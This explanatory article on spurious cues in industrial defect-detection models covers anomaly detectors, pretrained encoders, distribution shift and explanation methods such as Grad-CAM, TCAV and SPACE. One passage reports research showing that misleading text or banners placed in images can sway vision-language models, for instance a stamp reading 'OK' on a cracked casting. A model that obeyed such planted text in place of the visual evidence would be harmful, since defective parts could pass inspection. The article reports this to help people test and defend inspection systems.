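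The group had made this argument earlier in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020), which examined three other types of detector. They compared each model's heatmaps with human-drawn defect outlines in the MVTec AD images. Their "Clever Hans score" is the AUROC minus the similarity between heatmap and outline, both on a scale of 0 to 100. A high score means the model ranks parts well but responds mostly to the wrong areas.

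| Detector | Category | AUROC | Similarity to the outlined defect | Clever Hans score | What the heatmap emphasised in an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 | The grain, instead of small holes |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 | Fine detail near the rim, instead of a large contamination in the centre |
| Deep one-class model | Zipper | 92.4 | 17.5 | 74.9 | The edge between fabric and background, instead of the open zipper |

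These scores probably overstate the problem somewhat, because a diffuse heatmap matches a sharp outline poorly even when it is brightest in the right place. Still, the examples show that each design has its own weakness.

Kernel density estimation uses almost the same formula as D2Neighbors. An image contains so many pixel values that all the stored images are at nearly the same distance from a new one. The soft minimum then gives them almost equal weight, and the score reduces to approximately

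o(x) ≈ ‖x − x̄‖² + constant,

where x̄ is the average of all the good images. Grain differs from one piece of wood to the next and blurs together in the average, so every new piece differs from the average along its grain, and those differences can outweigh a small hole.

An autoencoder compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it, and a large error suggests a defect. On the bottle, the network reconstructed the contamination more easily than some harmless detail near the rim. In the extreme case, the network reproduces a defect perfectly and the error disappears. *A Feature Shuffling and Restoration Strategy for Universal Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) calls this failure the "identical shortcut". Kauffmann and colleagues found that combining several detectors worked better than using one, because their weaknesses partly cancelled out.

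The data still matter. In the example of the two moulds, the remedy is to use more varied images of good parts or, for detectors like PatchCore, to change the memory bank. More images with the same noise would not have helped with the resizing problem.

### What pretrained networks bring with them

PatchCore takes its features from a network pretrained on other images. According to *SPARC*, newer detectors increasingly take theirs from CLIP or DINO, two families of large pretrained models. A factory that uses such a model also inherits whatever cues the model learned from its original training data.

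OpenAI's CLIP learned by matching pictures from the internet to their captions. Words in a picture often help with this task, so the model became sensitive to them. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* traced which regions of two garbage truck photographs made their CLIP features similar, and found that a printed logo in the lower left corner contributed to the similarity.

They then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and it was right on 85.0% of 400 test images. When they added a similar logo to every image, accuracy fell to 80.5%. In 43 of its 78 errors on the images with logos, the classifier labelled another vehicle as a garbage truck. A network trained directly on labelled photographs lost only 0.6 percentage points. Of two networks pretrained without captions, one lost 0.3 points and the other lost none. Removing the ten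 internal feature maps that responded most to text restored CLIP's accuracy on images with logos to 85.0% and left its accuracy on images without logos unchanged. Removing twenty lowered accuracy to 81.2%, so this also removed useful information.

A medical experiment in the same work resembles the foundry's problem more closely. It used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. All the positive images came from one collection, while most of the negative ones came from another. Balanced accuracy was 88.6% overall but 75.2% within the collection that contained both classes, where the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images as positive. Analysis showed that the features responded to text and other annotations on the X-rays. Like the mould letters, these annotations varied with the source of the images.

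Pretrained networks also respond to traces that people can barely see. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 vision encoders, the networks that turn images into features, to see whether a simple classifier could tell from the features alone how a photograph was taken or processed. With encoders trained on captioned images, the classifier could exceed 80% accuracy for JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing. The researchers then hid 95% of each image to remove most of the information about its subject, and tried to identify the camera's manufacturer from nine possibilities. Guessing would be right 11% of the time, but accuracy exceeded 20% with all the caption-trained encoders and 30% with some.

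Traces left by the camera can outweigh a photograph's content when an encoder compares images. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the matching one among other images. Some encoders did this almost perfectly when the other images came from the same type of camera as the match. When the other images came from the same type of camera as the given photograph, one encoder's success rate fell below 85%, because shared camera traces made the wrong scenes look more similar. A memory bank relies on the same kind of comparison, so replacing an inspection camera could make images of every part, good or defective, less similar to the stored examples.

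*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines the origin of these traces. In large photo collections, the subject of a picture often correlates with how people took it. Football photographs, for instance, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test whether such correlations cause the sensitivity, the researchers recompressed a standard set of training images with 22 JPEG settings, varying how strictly they tied each class to one setting. Networks trained on the more strictly tied images depended more on the compression and were also more sensitive to resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not manipulated.

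In this controlled version of the foundry's problem, accuracy with strong ties fell on the original test images but rose on test images with the same ties as the training set.

These results attribute more of the problem to data than the work on D2Neighbors does, but the two explanations concern different stages. Correlations in the original photographs can lead an encoder to record which camera took them. A detector built on that encoder then has no labels to show that the camera is irrelevant. Stojnić and colleagues also found that adding blurred images during training made a network less sensitive to compression and resizing but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera traces. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to grey reduced both kinds of sensitivity. They did not test factory images, and colour changes could be harmful where discolouration is a defect.

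### Vision-language models as inspectors

Some developers now skip task-specific training and give the image to a model that handles both images and text. *GenAU* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. Models based on CLIP compare an image with descriptions of good and damaged objects. They locate defects well but describe them poorly. Chat-style models can describe a defect but do not by themselves outline it pixel by pixel. They can inspect the part directly or critique another model's decisions.

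MMAD, a benchmark for this use, has 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 images of industrial parts and packaged goods. *Inspect Before You Decide* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which the model also sees one picture of a good example. It reports 83.1% accuracy for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on questions about whether an item is defective. The original benchmark gives 95.2% for human experts and 86.9% for ordinary people. The comparison leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap between models and people may have narrowed.

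A model that describes defects well may not detect them well. *InspectorGPT* (2026) reports results for two models, OmniAD and JUDO, that developers had tuned to reason about defects. They described defects better than the general model they started from, by 2.9 and 20.1 percentage points, but were worse at telling good parts from defective ones, scoring 68.8% and 64.5% compared with 70.5% before tuning.

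To improve detection, Chen and colleagues had a model re-examine close-ups of suspicious regions, and accuracy on the MVTec AD images rose from 86.9% to 91.0%. One variant used only evidence of a defect to guide the second look, while another also used evidence that a region was normal. The second variant was 0.7 points more accurate because it made nine fewer false rejects, though it missed two more defects. It would therefore be more expensive to use if a missed defect costs more than 4.5 times as much as a false reject.

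An engineer could tell a model to ignore a spurious cue such as the mould letter, but detectors may not follow such instructions reliably. *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection* (Samele, Lomurno and colleagues, 2026) tested three specialised detectors by telling each to inspect one component, such as the blue wire in a cable. The reported AUROC was 90.3% when the other test images showed only perfect products, but fell to 66.3% when the researchers added images with defects elsewhere on the product, which the detector should have ignored. For one detector, the prompt's wording made little difference unless the researchers removed the object's name.

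They also tested the detectors on a manufacturer's photographs of electrical panels, using separate instructions for each type of defect. The three detectors reached AUROCs of 71.2%, 50.5% and 31.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The study left out general chat-style models, which may follow such instructions better, because they do not produce the defect maps that it measured.

Text in the image can influence these models too. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading words lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average, and *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) finds that symbols and loosely related text can also mislead. Foundries print letters, numbers and inspection stamps on parts, and these marks look natural in the image, which may make them more misleading. *FusionAudit* (2026) compares text that fits the scene with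 a banner pasted over the picture. In two of three groups of models, the fitting text had a stronger effect, by 13.6% and 15.0%. These tests used general pictures, charts and documents, so they do not show how often a stamp reading "OK" would lead a model to pass a cracked casting.

A model can also attend to text without relying on it. In one *FusionAudit* example, a banner stated that the correct answer was "yes". The model's attention, a measure of which regions it draws on, was concentrated on the banner, but the model still correctly answered "no". A bright spot over a mould letter is therefore a reason to test the same casting with the letter covered, since only a changed decision would show that the letter mattered.

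## How much accuracy is lost when the factory changes?

An inspection model can lose accuracy when lamps age, a camera moves or a new part variant is introduced. These changes can cause a distribution shift, which means that the images the model processes in use differ from those it was built on. Measured losses range from almost nothing to about half of a detector's score. Spurious cues are one possible cause, but new conditions can also hide defects or make good parts look unfamiliar.

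| Cause of the loss | Example in the foundry | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious cue | A classifier passes defective castings from mould A | Errors cluster where the cue and the label disagree, although the defects are as visible as before |
| Harder images | Dim lighting hides small pinholes | Inspectors who see only the same images also miss more defects |
| Unfamiliar good parts | A new casting variant gets a high anomaly score | Accuracy recovers after the foundry adds good examples of the variant to the training set |

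Comparing accuracy before and after the change cannot show which of these causes lowered it, and more than one may have. For an anomaly detector, the causes also overlap, because an unfamiliar mould letter is both a misleading cue and a new feature of good parts.

### Lighting

Leading detectors often differ by less than one percentage point on older benchmarks such as MVTec AD. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, 2025) therefore built a harder benchmark with more than 8,000 images in eight inspection scenarios, including transparent objects, overlapping objects and extremely small defects. Every detector they tested averaged below 60% AU-PRO.

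AU-PRO (area under the per-region overlap curve) measures how well a detector locates defects. At each threshold, it averages the share of each defect region that the detector marks, so a small defect counts as much as a large one. The score summarises these averages up to a chosen limit on falsely marked pixels, usually 30% or 5%.

*SPARC* reports that PatchCore's AU-PRO, measured up to a 30% false positive rate, is 92.7% on MVTec AD and 53.8% on MVTec AD 2. The two benchmarks also contain different objects and defects, so lighting cannot account for the whole difference. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that most recent datasets have only four or five types of defect, while a real product may have more than 20.

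A fairer comparison uses two test sets from MVTec, the company that publishes the data. Both show the same scenes, one under regular lighting and the other under varied lighting, so different objects or defects cannot explain a drop in accuracy. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that the AU-PRO of a detector called MSFlow, at the 5% limit, was 51.1% lower under varied lighting. Poor lighting can hide a defect or make a good part look unusual, and the comparison does not separate these two causes.

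The size of the loss also depends on the measure. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compares two versions of one detector (M=1 and M=6) under individual lighting conditions. Under one condition, M=1 lost 5.1 points of image-level AUROC and M=6 lost 1.7, but M=6 lost more AU-PRO (9.3 points against 4.3). Overexposure slightly raised the AUROC of both versions. These figures come from one training run, with only 4 to 12 good images in each group, so small differences may be due to chance.

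### Background and viewpoint

Mechanics inspect aircraft engine blades through small access holes, whose position determines the camera's view. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues created the AeBAD dataset to imitate this problem (*Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*, 2023). They trained detectors on 521 images of good blades and tested them on images taken under the same conditions or with a new background, new lighting or a new viewpoint.

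| Image-level AUROC (%) | Same conditions | New background | New lighting | New viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 75.2 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 60.1 |
| Reverse distillation | 82.4 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 71.9 |
| NSA | 66.5 | 48.8 | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| MMR | 85.6 | 84.4 | 88.8 | 79.9 |

PatchCore's average over the four columns is 71.0%, compared with 99.1% on MVTec AD. Most of this 28-point gap was there before conditions changed, since PatchCore already scored 24 points lower on blades photographed under the same conditions as the training images. Variation in the blades' size and position within the picture probably explains part of that drop. The new viewpoint lowered the score a further 15 points, while the new background and lighting each lowered it by about one.

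NSA, which learns from artificial defects pasted into good images, lost 18 points on new backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor results to the pasted defects, many of which landed on the background instead of the blade. MMR, their own method, learns to predict hidden patches of a good blade from the visible ones. MMR did best in every column but still lost about 6 points when the viewpoint changed.

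Reverse distillation scored higher under new lighting than under the original. The columns contain different images, so differences of a few points may only mean that some defects were easier to find. In videos of rotating blades, PatchCore did better from one unfamiliar viewpoint (86.0%) than from a viewpoint close to those in training (71.1%).

As conditions changed, PatchCore and reverse distillation tended to reject good blades, while NSA tended to miss defects.

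### Mixed conditions and a single threshold

A production line usually applies one threshold to every image, even if the lighting varies. Suppose good and defective parts score 1 and 2 in normal light, and 3 and 4 in dim light. The AUROC is 100% in either light alone. With both kinds of image together, a good part in dim light scores higher than a defective part in normal light, so one of the four pairs of good and defective parts is in the wrong order and the AUROC falls to 75%. Separate thresholds of 1.5 for normal light and 3.5 for dim light would classify all four parts correctly.

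Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, measured how much lost accuracy such thresholds could recover. Their test images came from MVTec LOCO, a benchmark of products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They assigned each image at random to one of seven conditions: unchanged, darkened by 20%, 40% or 60%, or with its contents shrunk by 5%, 10% or 15%. They calculated AUROC within each altered condition, then over the mixture. CSAD, SALAD and LogSAD in the table are detectors designed for faults like those in MVTec LOCO.

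| Detector | Original AUROC (%) | Mixed AUROC (%) | Points lost within conditions | Further points lost by mixing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 68.1 | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 62.3 | 10.8 | 23.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.2 | 73.9 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 65.7 | 7.1 | 2.6 |

The total losses range from 9.7 to 34.1 points. Setting a separate threshold for each condition could recover much of SALAD's loss, because its scores mostly moved up or down together, as in the example of normal and dim light. This would help CSAD much less, because it became worse at telling good products from faulty ones even within a single condition.

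Efe and Temizel also trained a classifier on good images and on copies that an AI image editor had altered to show faults. Each pair had the same lighting, so the classifier could not use brightness to tell them apart. On darkened or shrunken images, its AUROC fell only from 93.2% to 92.5%, although it had seen no such images in training. On unaltered images it scored 3 to 5 points lower than SALAD and CSAD, so a factory with tightly controlled cameras might do better with one of those.

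The study simulated only two kinds of change and did not test surface defects. Real dim lighting also adds noise and uneven shadows.

### Reflective metal parts at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States makes specialised metal parts in small numbers. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) tested 19 anomaly detectors on the lab's BowTie dataset, which has 1,360 images from ten trays of highly reflective parts. Inspectors had labelled 1,241 of them good and 119 defective. The researchers excluded one tray because its colour and zoom did not match the others, and sorted the remaining 1,224 images into three colour profiles.

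Each profile had its own model, trained on about 300 images of good parts. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for defective and good parts. The table shows five of the detectors. Each cell has the original score on the left and the score from a later run without suspicious training images on the right.

| Detector | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD | 0.872 → 0.884 | 0.760 → 0.744 | 0.716 → 0.684 |
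| CFlow | 0.863 → 0.852 | 0.170 → 0.531 | 0.721 → 0.309 |
| Dinomaly | 0.861 → 0.956 | 0.712 → 0.735 | 0.744 → 0.849 |
| PatchCore | 0.817 → 0.798 | 0.500 → 0.764 | 0.820 → 0.723 |
| DRAEM | 0.719 → 0.689 | 0.657 → 0.852 | 0.686 → 0.360 |

In the original runs, EfficientAD was the best of the 19 detectors on profiles 1 and 2, PatchCore was best on profile 3, and Dinomaly was best when the researchers pooled the profiles. CFlow was among the best on profile 1 but the worst on profile 2, where it evidently rejected every image. The profile 2 test set had 39 good images and 10 defective ones. CFlow's F1 was 0.34 for defective parts and zero for good ones, an average of 0.17, which is what a detector gets by rejecting all 49.

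Small changes in how the images were prepared also had large effects. Converting the images to grey raised CFlow's score by 0.558 on profile 2 but lowered it by 0.440 on profile 1. Raising the resolution to 448 by 448 pixels improved PatchCore's results on all three profiles but worsened CFlow's on two of them.

The researchers trained and tested each model within a single profile, so these results do not measure how a model trained on one profile performs on another. The profiles also differ in defect type as well as colour, with all the chips in profile 2 and all the voids in profile 3. There were so few defective test images that a handful of different decisions could change the ranking.

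Detectors with very different designs had all scored below the levels typical on cleaner benchmarks, so the researchers suspected the training images. They ran each of the 19 models on the "good" images it had learned from and marked for expert review any image that at least six models flagged as anomalous. The paper does not give the number of marked images or the experts' verdicts.

Removing the marked images before retraining improved Dinomaly's score on every profile but nearly halved DRAEM's on profile 3, as the table shows. An image that many models flag as unusual may show an overlooked defect or a good part with a rare reflection. Deleting images of good parts narrows the range of normal appearances the detector learns. Szklarzewski and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing such images selectively instead of deleting them all.

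The laboratory then began using a review tool that leaves the decision to the inspector. Inspectors used to look at images in one program and enter their decisions in a spreadsheet, without recording where on the part they had seen a defect. In the new tool, a detector's heatmap shows suspicious areas and a segmentation model called SAM outlines each one. The inspector accepts, rejects or adjusts the outlines and separately decides whether the part passes. The tool stores the results, which can later be used as training data. The tool was still in early operational testing when the paper appeared, and the researchers had not yet measured whether it made inspection faster or more consistent.

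### Gradual drift and new parts

Some changes, such as a lamp dimming, a lens going out of focus or a tool wearing, are too slow for staff to notice from day to day. The threshold gradually stops matching the images, which is one reason to monitor a model after launch. In *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, Weatherly and Lin (2026) simulated this drift with photographs of magnetic tiles. They changed the colours, blur or geometry of the images in ten increasingly severe steps and updated each detector with good images at every step.

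After the last update, PatchCore's average AUROC over all ten steps was 83.6% for colour drift and 83.2% for blur. Its recall was 53.0% for colour drift and 68.5% for blur, with the threshold set so that 2.5% of the training scores exceeded it. DINOSaur, the researchers' own detector, stores a separate memory bank for each step and compares a patch only with stored patches from nearby positions. It reached an AUROC of 92.8% and a recall of 86.1% for colour drift, and 89.1% and 67.6% for blur.

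Under geometric drift, which included rotation, shifting and shearing, every detector fell to about the level of guessing. These distortions also left artificial borders in the images, so the result may overstate the effect of a slightly displaced camera. Because the researchers supplied good images at each step, the benchmark measures how well detectors adapt, and a detector that nobody updates could do worse.

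A new part variant is a more abrupt change, and direct evidence on it is scarce. In the gearbox study described earlier, which is one of the closer examples, F1 fell sharply on unfamiliar categories of component. Marcjan, Wilk-Kołodziejczyk and Corizzo (2026), in *InCLAD*, study a related problem by giving detectors good images of up to 27 components, one component after another. After each update, they test the detector on all the components so far to see whether it has forgotten the earlier ones. This differs from testing an existing model on a variant it has never seen.

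### Filtering out lighting and camera effects

Some newer methods try to remove the effects of lighting and cameras from a detector's features. Let r be the difference between a patch's features and those expected of a good part, and let the columns of V be perpendicular directions of length 1 in which new conditions tend to move features. The filtered difference is

r′ = r − VVᵀr.

If an image has the feature vector r = (3, 4) and lighting moves features only along the first axis, the filter removes the first component and leaves (0, 4). It would also remove any evidence of a defect along that axis.

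*SPARC* takes up to eight images of good parts from the new lot and, at each position in the image, ignores the ways they differ from one another. With this method, PatchCore's image-level AUROC rose from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2, but only from 64.1% to 66.3% on AeBAD. In those tests, the eight examples could come from the same scenes as the test images, and the gains were smaller when the researchers kept the scenes separate. The method can also make detection worse if good parts naturally vary in the same way as defects.

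*NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) needs no images from the new conditions. It changes the brightness, colour and background of defect-free training images, records how the features change, and removes the 32 directions in which they change most. On AeBAD, this raised the average AUROC from 86.7% to 91.0%.

They also measured how closely lighting effects and defects overlap. On AeBAD, the 32 directions contained 42% of the squared difference r in both good and defective patches, compared with the 4% expected by chance. The filter therefore removes a good deal of defect evidence, but it shrinks r by similar proportions in good and defective patches, so the contrast between them changes by less than 5%. Viewpoint remained the weakest condition, with an AUROC of 86.0%, because none of the altered training images imitated a moved camera.

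## How can a spurious cue be found before the model is used?

A classifier can score 100% on its test images even if it relies on a spurious cue, so reviewers have to examine how it reaches its decisions. A heatmap is the easiest place to start because it needs only the trained model and one image. Grouping heatmaps and extracting concepts require a whole dataset. Altering images to see whether the decision changes gives more direct evidence, but reviewers must first suspect a particular cue.

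### Two ways to make a heatmap

Many inspection models are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) combines the feature maps from the last convolutional layer into a single heatmap. The filters in that layer respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and their maps still show where those patterns are.

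Let y be the network's score for "defective" and Aᵏ its k-th feature map. Grad-CAM calculates how fast y would rise with a small increase in each cell of Aᵏ, and averages these rates over the map's Z cells to get a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The last step enlarges L to the size of the image. Suppose one feature map responds to pinholes and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to letters and has a weight of 0.8. A cell where only the pinhole map is active, with a value of 3, gets 1.5, and a cell where only the letter map is active, with a value of 4, gets 3.2. The letter therefore looks about twice as bright as the pinhole.

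The resulting heatmap is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last feature maps had 14 by 14 cells. On one of the foundry's 900-pixel images, each cell would cover about 64 by 64 pixels, and a pinhole 10 pixels across would fill about 2% of a cell. The heatmap could not separate a pinhole from the edge of a letter beside it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which the Berlin researchers applied to D2Neighbors, works back through a neural network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its input. As Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, explain, the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the model's output:

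Σₚ Rₚ = f(x).

The two-input model described earlier, for example, passes a defective casting from mould A because the pinholes add k to its score and the mould subtracts 4k, giving −3k. Grad-CAM discards negative totals, so its heatmap of "defective" for this casting could show only the pinholes. A reviewer might conclude that the model had used the right evidence, when the mould had outweighed it.

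Other methods alter an image many times and record how the output changes. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 industrial and medical studies, found that these methods give more detail but take more computation. Gradient and propagation methods are fast enough for near real-time use but locate evidence only roughly. The review found no method that was best throughout.

### From single heatmaps to recurring patterns

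A model may use different evidence for different images of the same class. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an older type of image classifier trained on a public set of 9,963 photographs. Its heatmaps for some horse pictures were brightest in the lower left corner, on a small tag naming the photograph's source. Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. A reviewer who checked five horse pictures at random would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no tag.

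The researchers therefore developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which computes a heatmap for every image in a class and groups similar heatmaps. A reviewer then looks at examples from each group. For horses, SpRAy found four groups: a horse with its rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

SpRAy's grouping also revealed a cue that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 of a neural network's classes by eye. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding added to make the pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Factories also crop and pad images, so the same could happen there.

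Grouping by position would put a letter in a fixed place into a clear group, but it might put a letter next to a common defect site into the same group as the defect. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, use two extra models to separate spurious cues from genuine evidence of defects. In the foundry, one would learn to recognise the mould, and the other would learn to detect defects from images with equal numbers of good and defective castings from each mould.

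For each image, the method divides all three models' heatmaps into the same grid and ranks the cells by brightness. Let u be the ranks from the model under review, v those from the mould model and w those from the balanced model. The method removes from u and v whatever a straight-line fit to w can predict, and correlates what remains:

ρ = corr(u − û(w), v − v̂(w)).

A high ρ means that the reviewed model and the mould model emphasise the same areas, and that the balanced model doesn't account for the overlap. The method then locates the cells responsible and groups images with similar patterns. On faces, birds and three kinds of medical image, Achara and colleagues found several patterns within one dataset, with different error rates, which an average over all images could hide. However, the user must know which attribute to test, and the foundry would have had to photograph castings from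 the two missing groups to train the balanced model.

### Measuring the effect of a concept

Concept methods try to describe what a network has learned across a whole class. In 2018 Kim and colleagues proposed TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures the effect of a concept chosen by a person. To test the effect of mould letters, a reviewer would collect image patches with letters and a set of random patches. One layer of the network turns each patch into a list of numbers. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets, and the vector v, perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, points towards the side with the letter patches.

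The sensitivity of an image x to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) is the list of numbers for the image and h is the rest of the network, which turns that list into the score for "defective". If the gradient ∇h is (0.3, −0.2) and v is (0.8, 0.6), then S = 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12. A small step towards "letter" would raise the score. The importance scores given earlier for the foundry's concepts are TCAV scores, the share of images in the class with a positive sensitivity. If S were positive for 120 of the 141 defective castings, the score would be 0.85. TCAV cannot find a cue that nobody thinks to test, which led to methods that produce the concepts automatically.

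### Cutting concepts out of the images

SPACE, the method that found the cues in the foundry's classifier, has five steps, as Posada-Moreno and colleagues describe:

1. **Cut patches.** SPACE divides each defective image into equal squares and makes a Grad-CAM heatmap. It keeps the tenth of the squares with the highest average importance, ignoring pixels with none.
2. **Tile without rescaling.** It repeats each square across and down until the copies fill an image of the size the network expects.
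3. **Cluster.** It passes the tiled images through the network, compresses the resulting lists to 30 numbers and groups the ones that lie close together. The clustering method sets the number of groups itself and can leave out patches that fit nowhere.
4. **Build random comparison concepts.** It cuts random squares from images of the other class and tiles them the same way. Otherwise the test might measure the effect of tiling instead of the content of the patch.
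5. **Test importance.** It repeatedly computes TCAV scores for each concept and for random patches, and uses a t-test to check whether they differ by more than chance.

ACE, an earlier method from Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), follows the same outline but cuts patches along edges of colour and brightness, pads each one with a plain colour and enlarges it to fill the image. Enlarging changes the size of any defect in the patch, which matters in inspection because a fixed camera always shows a pinhole at about the same scale. In one of the foundry runs, SPACE cut each 900-pixel image into 18 by 18 squares, each 50 pixels wide. Tiling keeps a 10-pixel pinhole at its original size, while enlarging a 50-pixel patch to 900 pixels would make the pinhole 180 pixels wide. A filter that had learned to detect pinholes might not respond to it. Cutting along edges also removes the surroundings of a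 crack or hole, which the network may need to recognise it.

The two methods gave very different results:

| Images | SPACE | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked concrete | One concept per run, showing cracks, with the maximum score of 1.0 | About 80% of concepts showed ordinary concrete, and no score exceeded 0.61 |
| Metal nuts with colour marks | The top concepts in both runs showed the marks | One of three runs found no concept with the marks |
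| Castings | Pinholes, yellow lines and letters | Yellow lines and large areas of metal, but no specific pinhole concept |

On the castings, ACE would have suggested that the network used only the yellow lines. A team that believed this might have discarded a model that had also learned something about pinholes.

In the wider comparison on concrete and nuts, the researchers counted how many concepts matched the real defect. This measure is sensible when the network has learned the task properly, but a method would score worse for correctly reporting a spurious cue. SPACE gives poor results when its squares are smaller than the defect, and the seams between tiles could look like a defect if the real defects are abrupt edges. Because SPACE uses Grad-CAM to select the squares, it may also miss a cue that Grad-CAM does not highlight.

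ECLAD (extracting concepts with local aggregated descriptors) finds concepts by grouping individual pixels instead of patches. It enlarges the feature maps from several layers to the size of the image and stacks them, so every pixel has a list of numbers describing its surroundings at several levels of detail. A clustering algorithm groups these lists across the dataset, and the centre of each group defines a concept. In a new image, ECLAD assigns every pixel to the nearest centre, which outlines each concept. A reviewer could then see which strokes of a letter belong to a concept and check whether nearby pinholes belong to another.

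The original ECLAD was slow because scoring each image took one run of the network for every combination of concept and class, or 20 runs for ten concepts and two classes. In *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0*, Posada-Moreno and colleagues replaced the score with one that needs a single run per image. They tried the new version on textiles, carbon-fibre reinforcement and solar modules, and the concepts it found matched the features human experts would use. The match is a good sign for those networks, but the trials did not test how reliably ECLAD would expose a spurious cue.

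### Altering the image

A reviewer who suspects a cue can test it directly by changing it and leaving everything else alone. The reviewer can cover the cue, replace it or add it to good parts. Another test is to remove the defect and leave the cue in place. If the letter is the only difference between the moulds, the two-input model shows why a single test may not be enough.

| Image | Change | Score | Decision |
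|---|---|---|---|
| Defective, mould B | None | 5k | Reject |
| Defective, mould B | Cover the letter | k | Reject |
| Defective, mould B | Replace the letter with mould A's | −3k | Pass |
| Defective, mould B | Remove the pinholes | 3k | Reject |
| Good, mould A | None | −5k | Pass |
| Good, mould A | Replace the letter with mould B's | 3k | Reject |

Covering the letter lowers the score by 80% but doesn't change the decision, so a reviewer who recorded only decisions might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the letter. Replacing the letter reverses the decision on both castings, and when the pinholes are removed, the letter alone is enough for a rejection.

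Lapuschkin and colleagues ran tests of this kind on the horse classifier. Cutting the source tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened its "horse" response but barely changed that of a neural network trained on the same photographs. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn the pasting test into a number. In inspection terms, their "spurious score" would be

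P(model rejects the image with the cue added | model passes it without the cue).

They count a model as relying on the cue if its score is above 0.85 and as normal if its score is below 0.1. A score of 0.4 would still matter in a factory, because adding the letter would make the model reject 40% of the castings it had passed.

Covering a region creates a problem of its own, because a grey box or blurred patch may be unlike anything in the training images. The output may then change because of the box and not because the letter is gone. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, avoid this "missingness bias" by deleting parts of the image outright. A vision transformer splits an image into small squares, called tokens, and can work with some of them missing. Kang and colleagues remove the 196 tokens one at a time and record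 the fall in the model's confidence:

Δₖ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ.

They then divide the average fall for tokens outside a box around the object by the average for tokens inside it. A ratio above 1 indicates that the model depends more on the surroundings than on the object. A second version compares the largest single falls instead of the averages, so a small watermark can stand out. On ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, networks with the same architecture relied on the surroundings to different degrees depending on how they were trained.

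For castings, the box would have to enclose the defect rather than the whole casting, because a mould letter is part of the casting. Removing one token at a time can also understate the effect of a cue that covers several tokens, because the rest of the letter may still be readable.

### Removing information from wafer maps

A semiconductor wafer holds many chips, and a wafer map shows which ones failed. Engineers use the pattern of failures to trace the fault, because a scratch and a ring at the wafer's edge have different causes. Tolani removed information from these maps in stages to find out how much a network needs to classify the pattern. The study used 25,513 maps showing eight types of defect.

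The first version marked every failed chip as good, leaving only the layout of the chips. The second kept the number of failures but scattered them at random. The third scattered the failures within each of eight rings around the centre, so the number in each ring stayed the same. Tolani trained separate networks on each version and on the original maps. The measure is macro-F1, the average F1 over the eight types.

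| Information kept | Macro-F1 (95% interval) | Edge ring | Centre | Near-full | Scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip layout | 0.383 (0.366–0.399) | 0.900 | 0.723 | 0.051 | 0.207 |
| Layout and failure count | 0.580 (0.567–0.593) | 0.892 | 0.710 | 0.948 | 0.276 |
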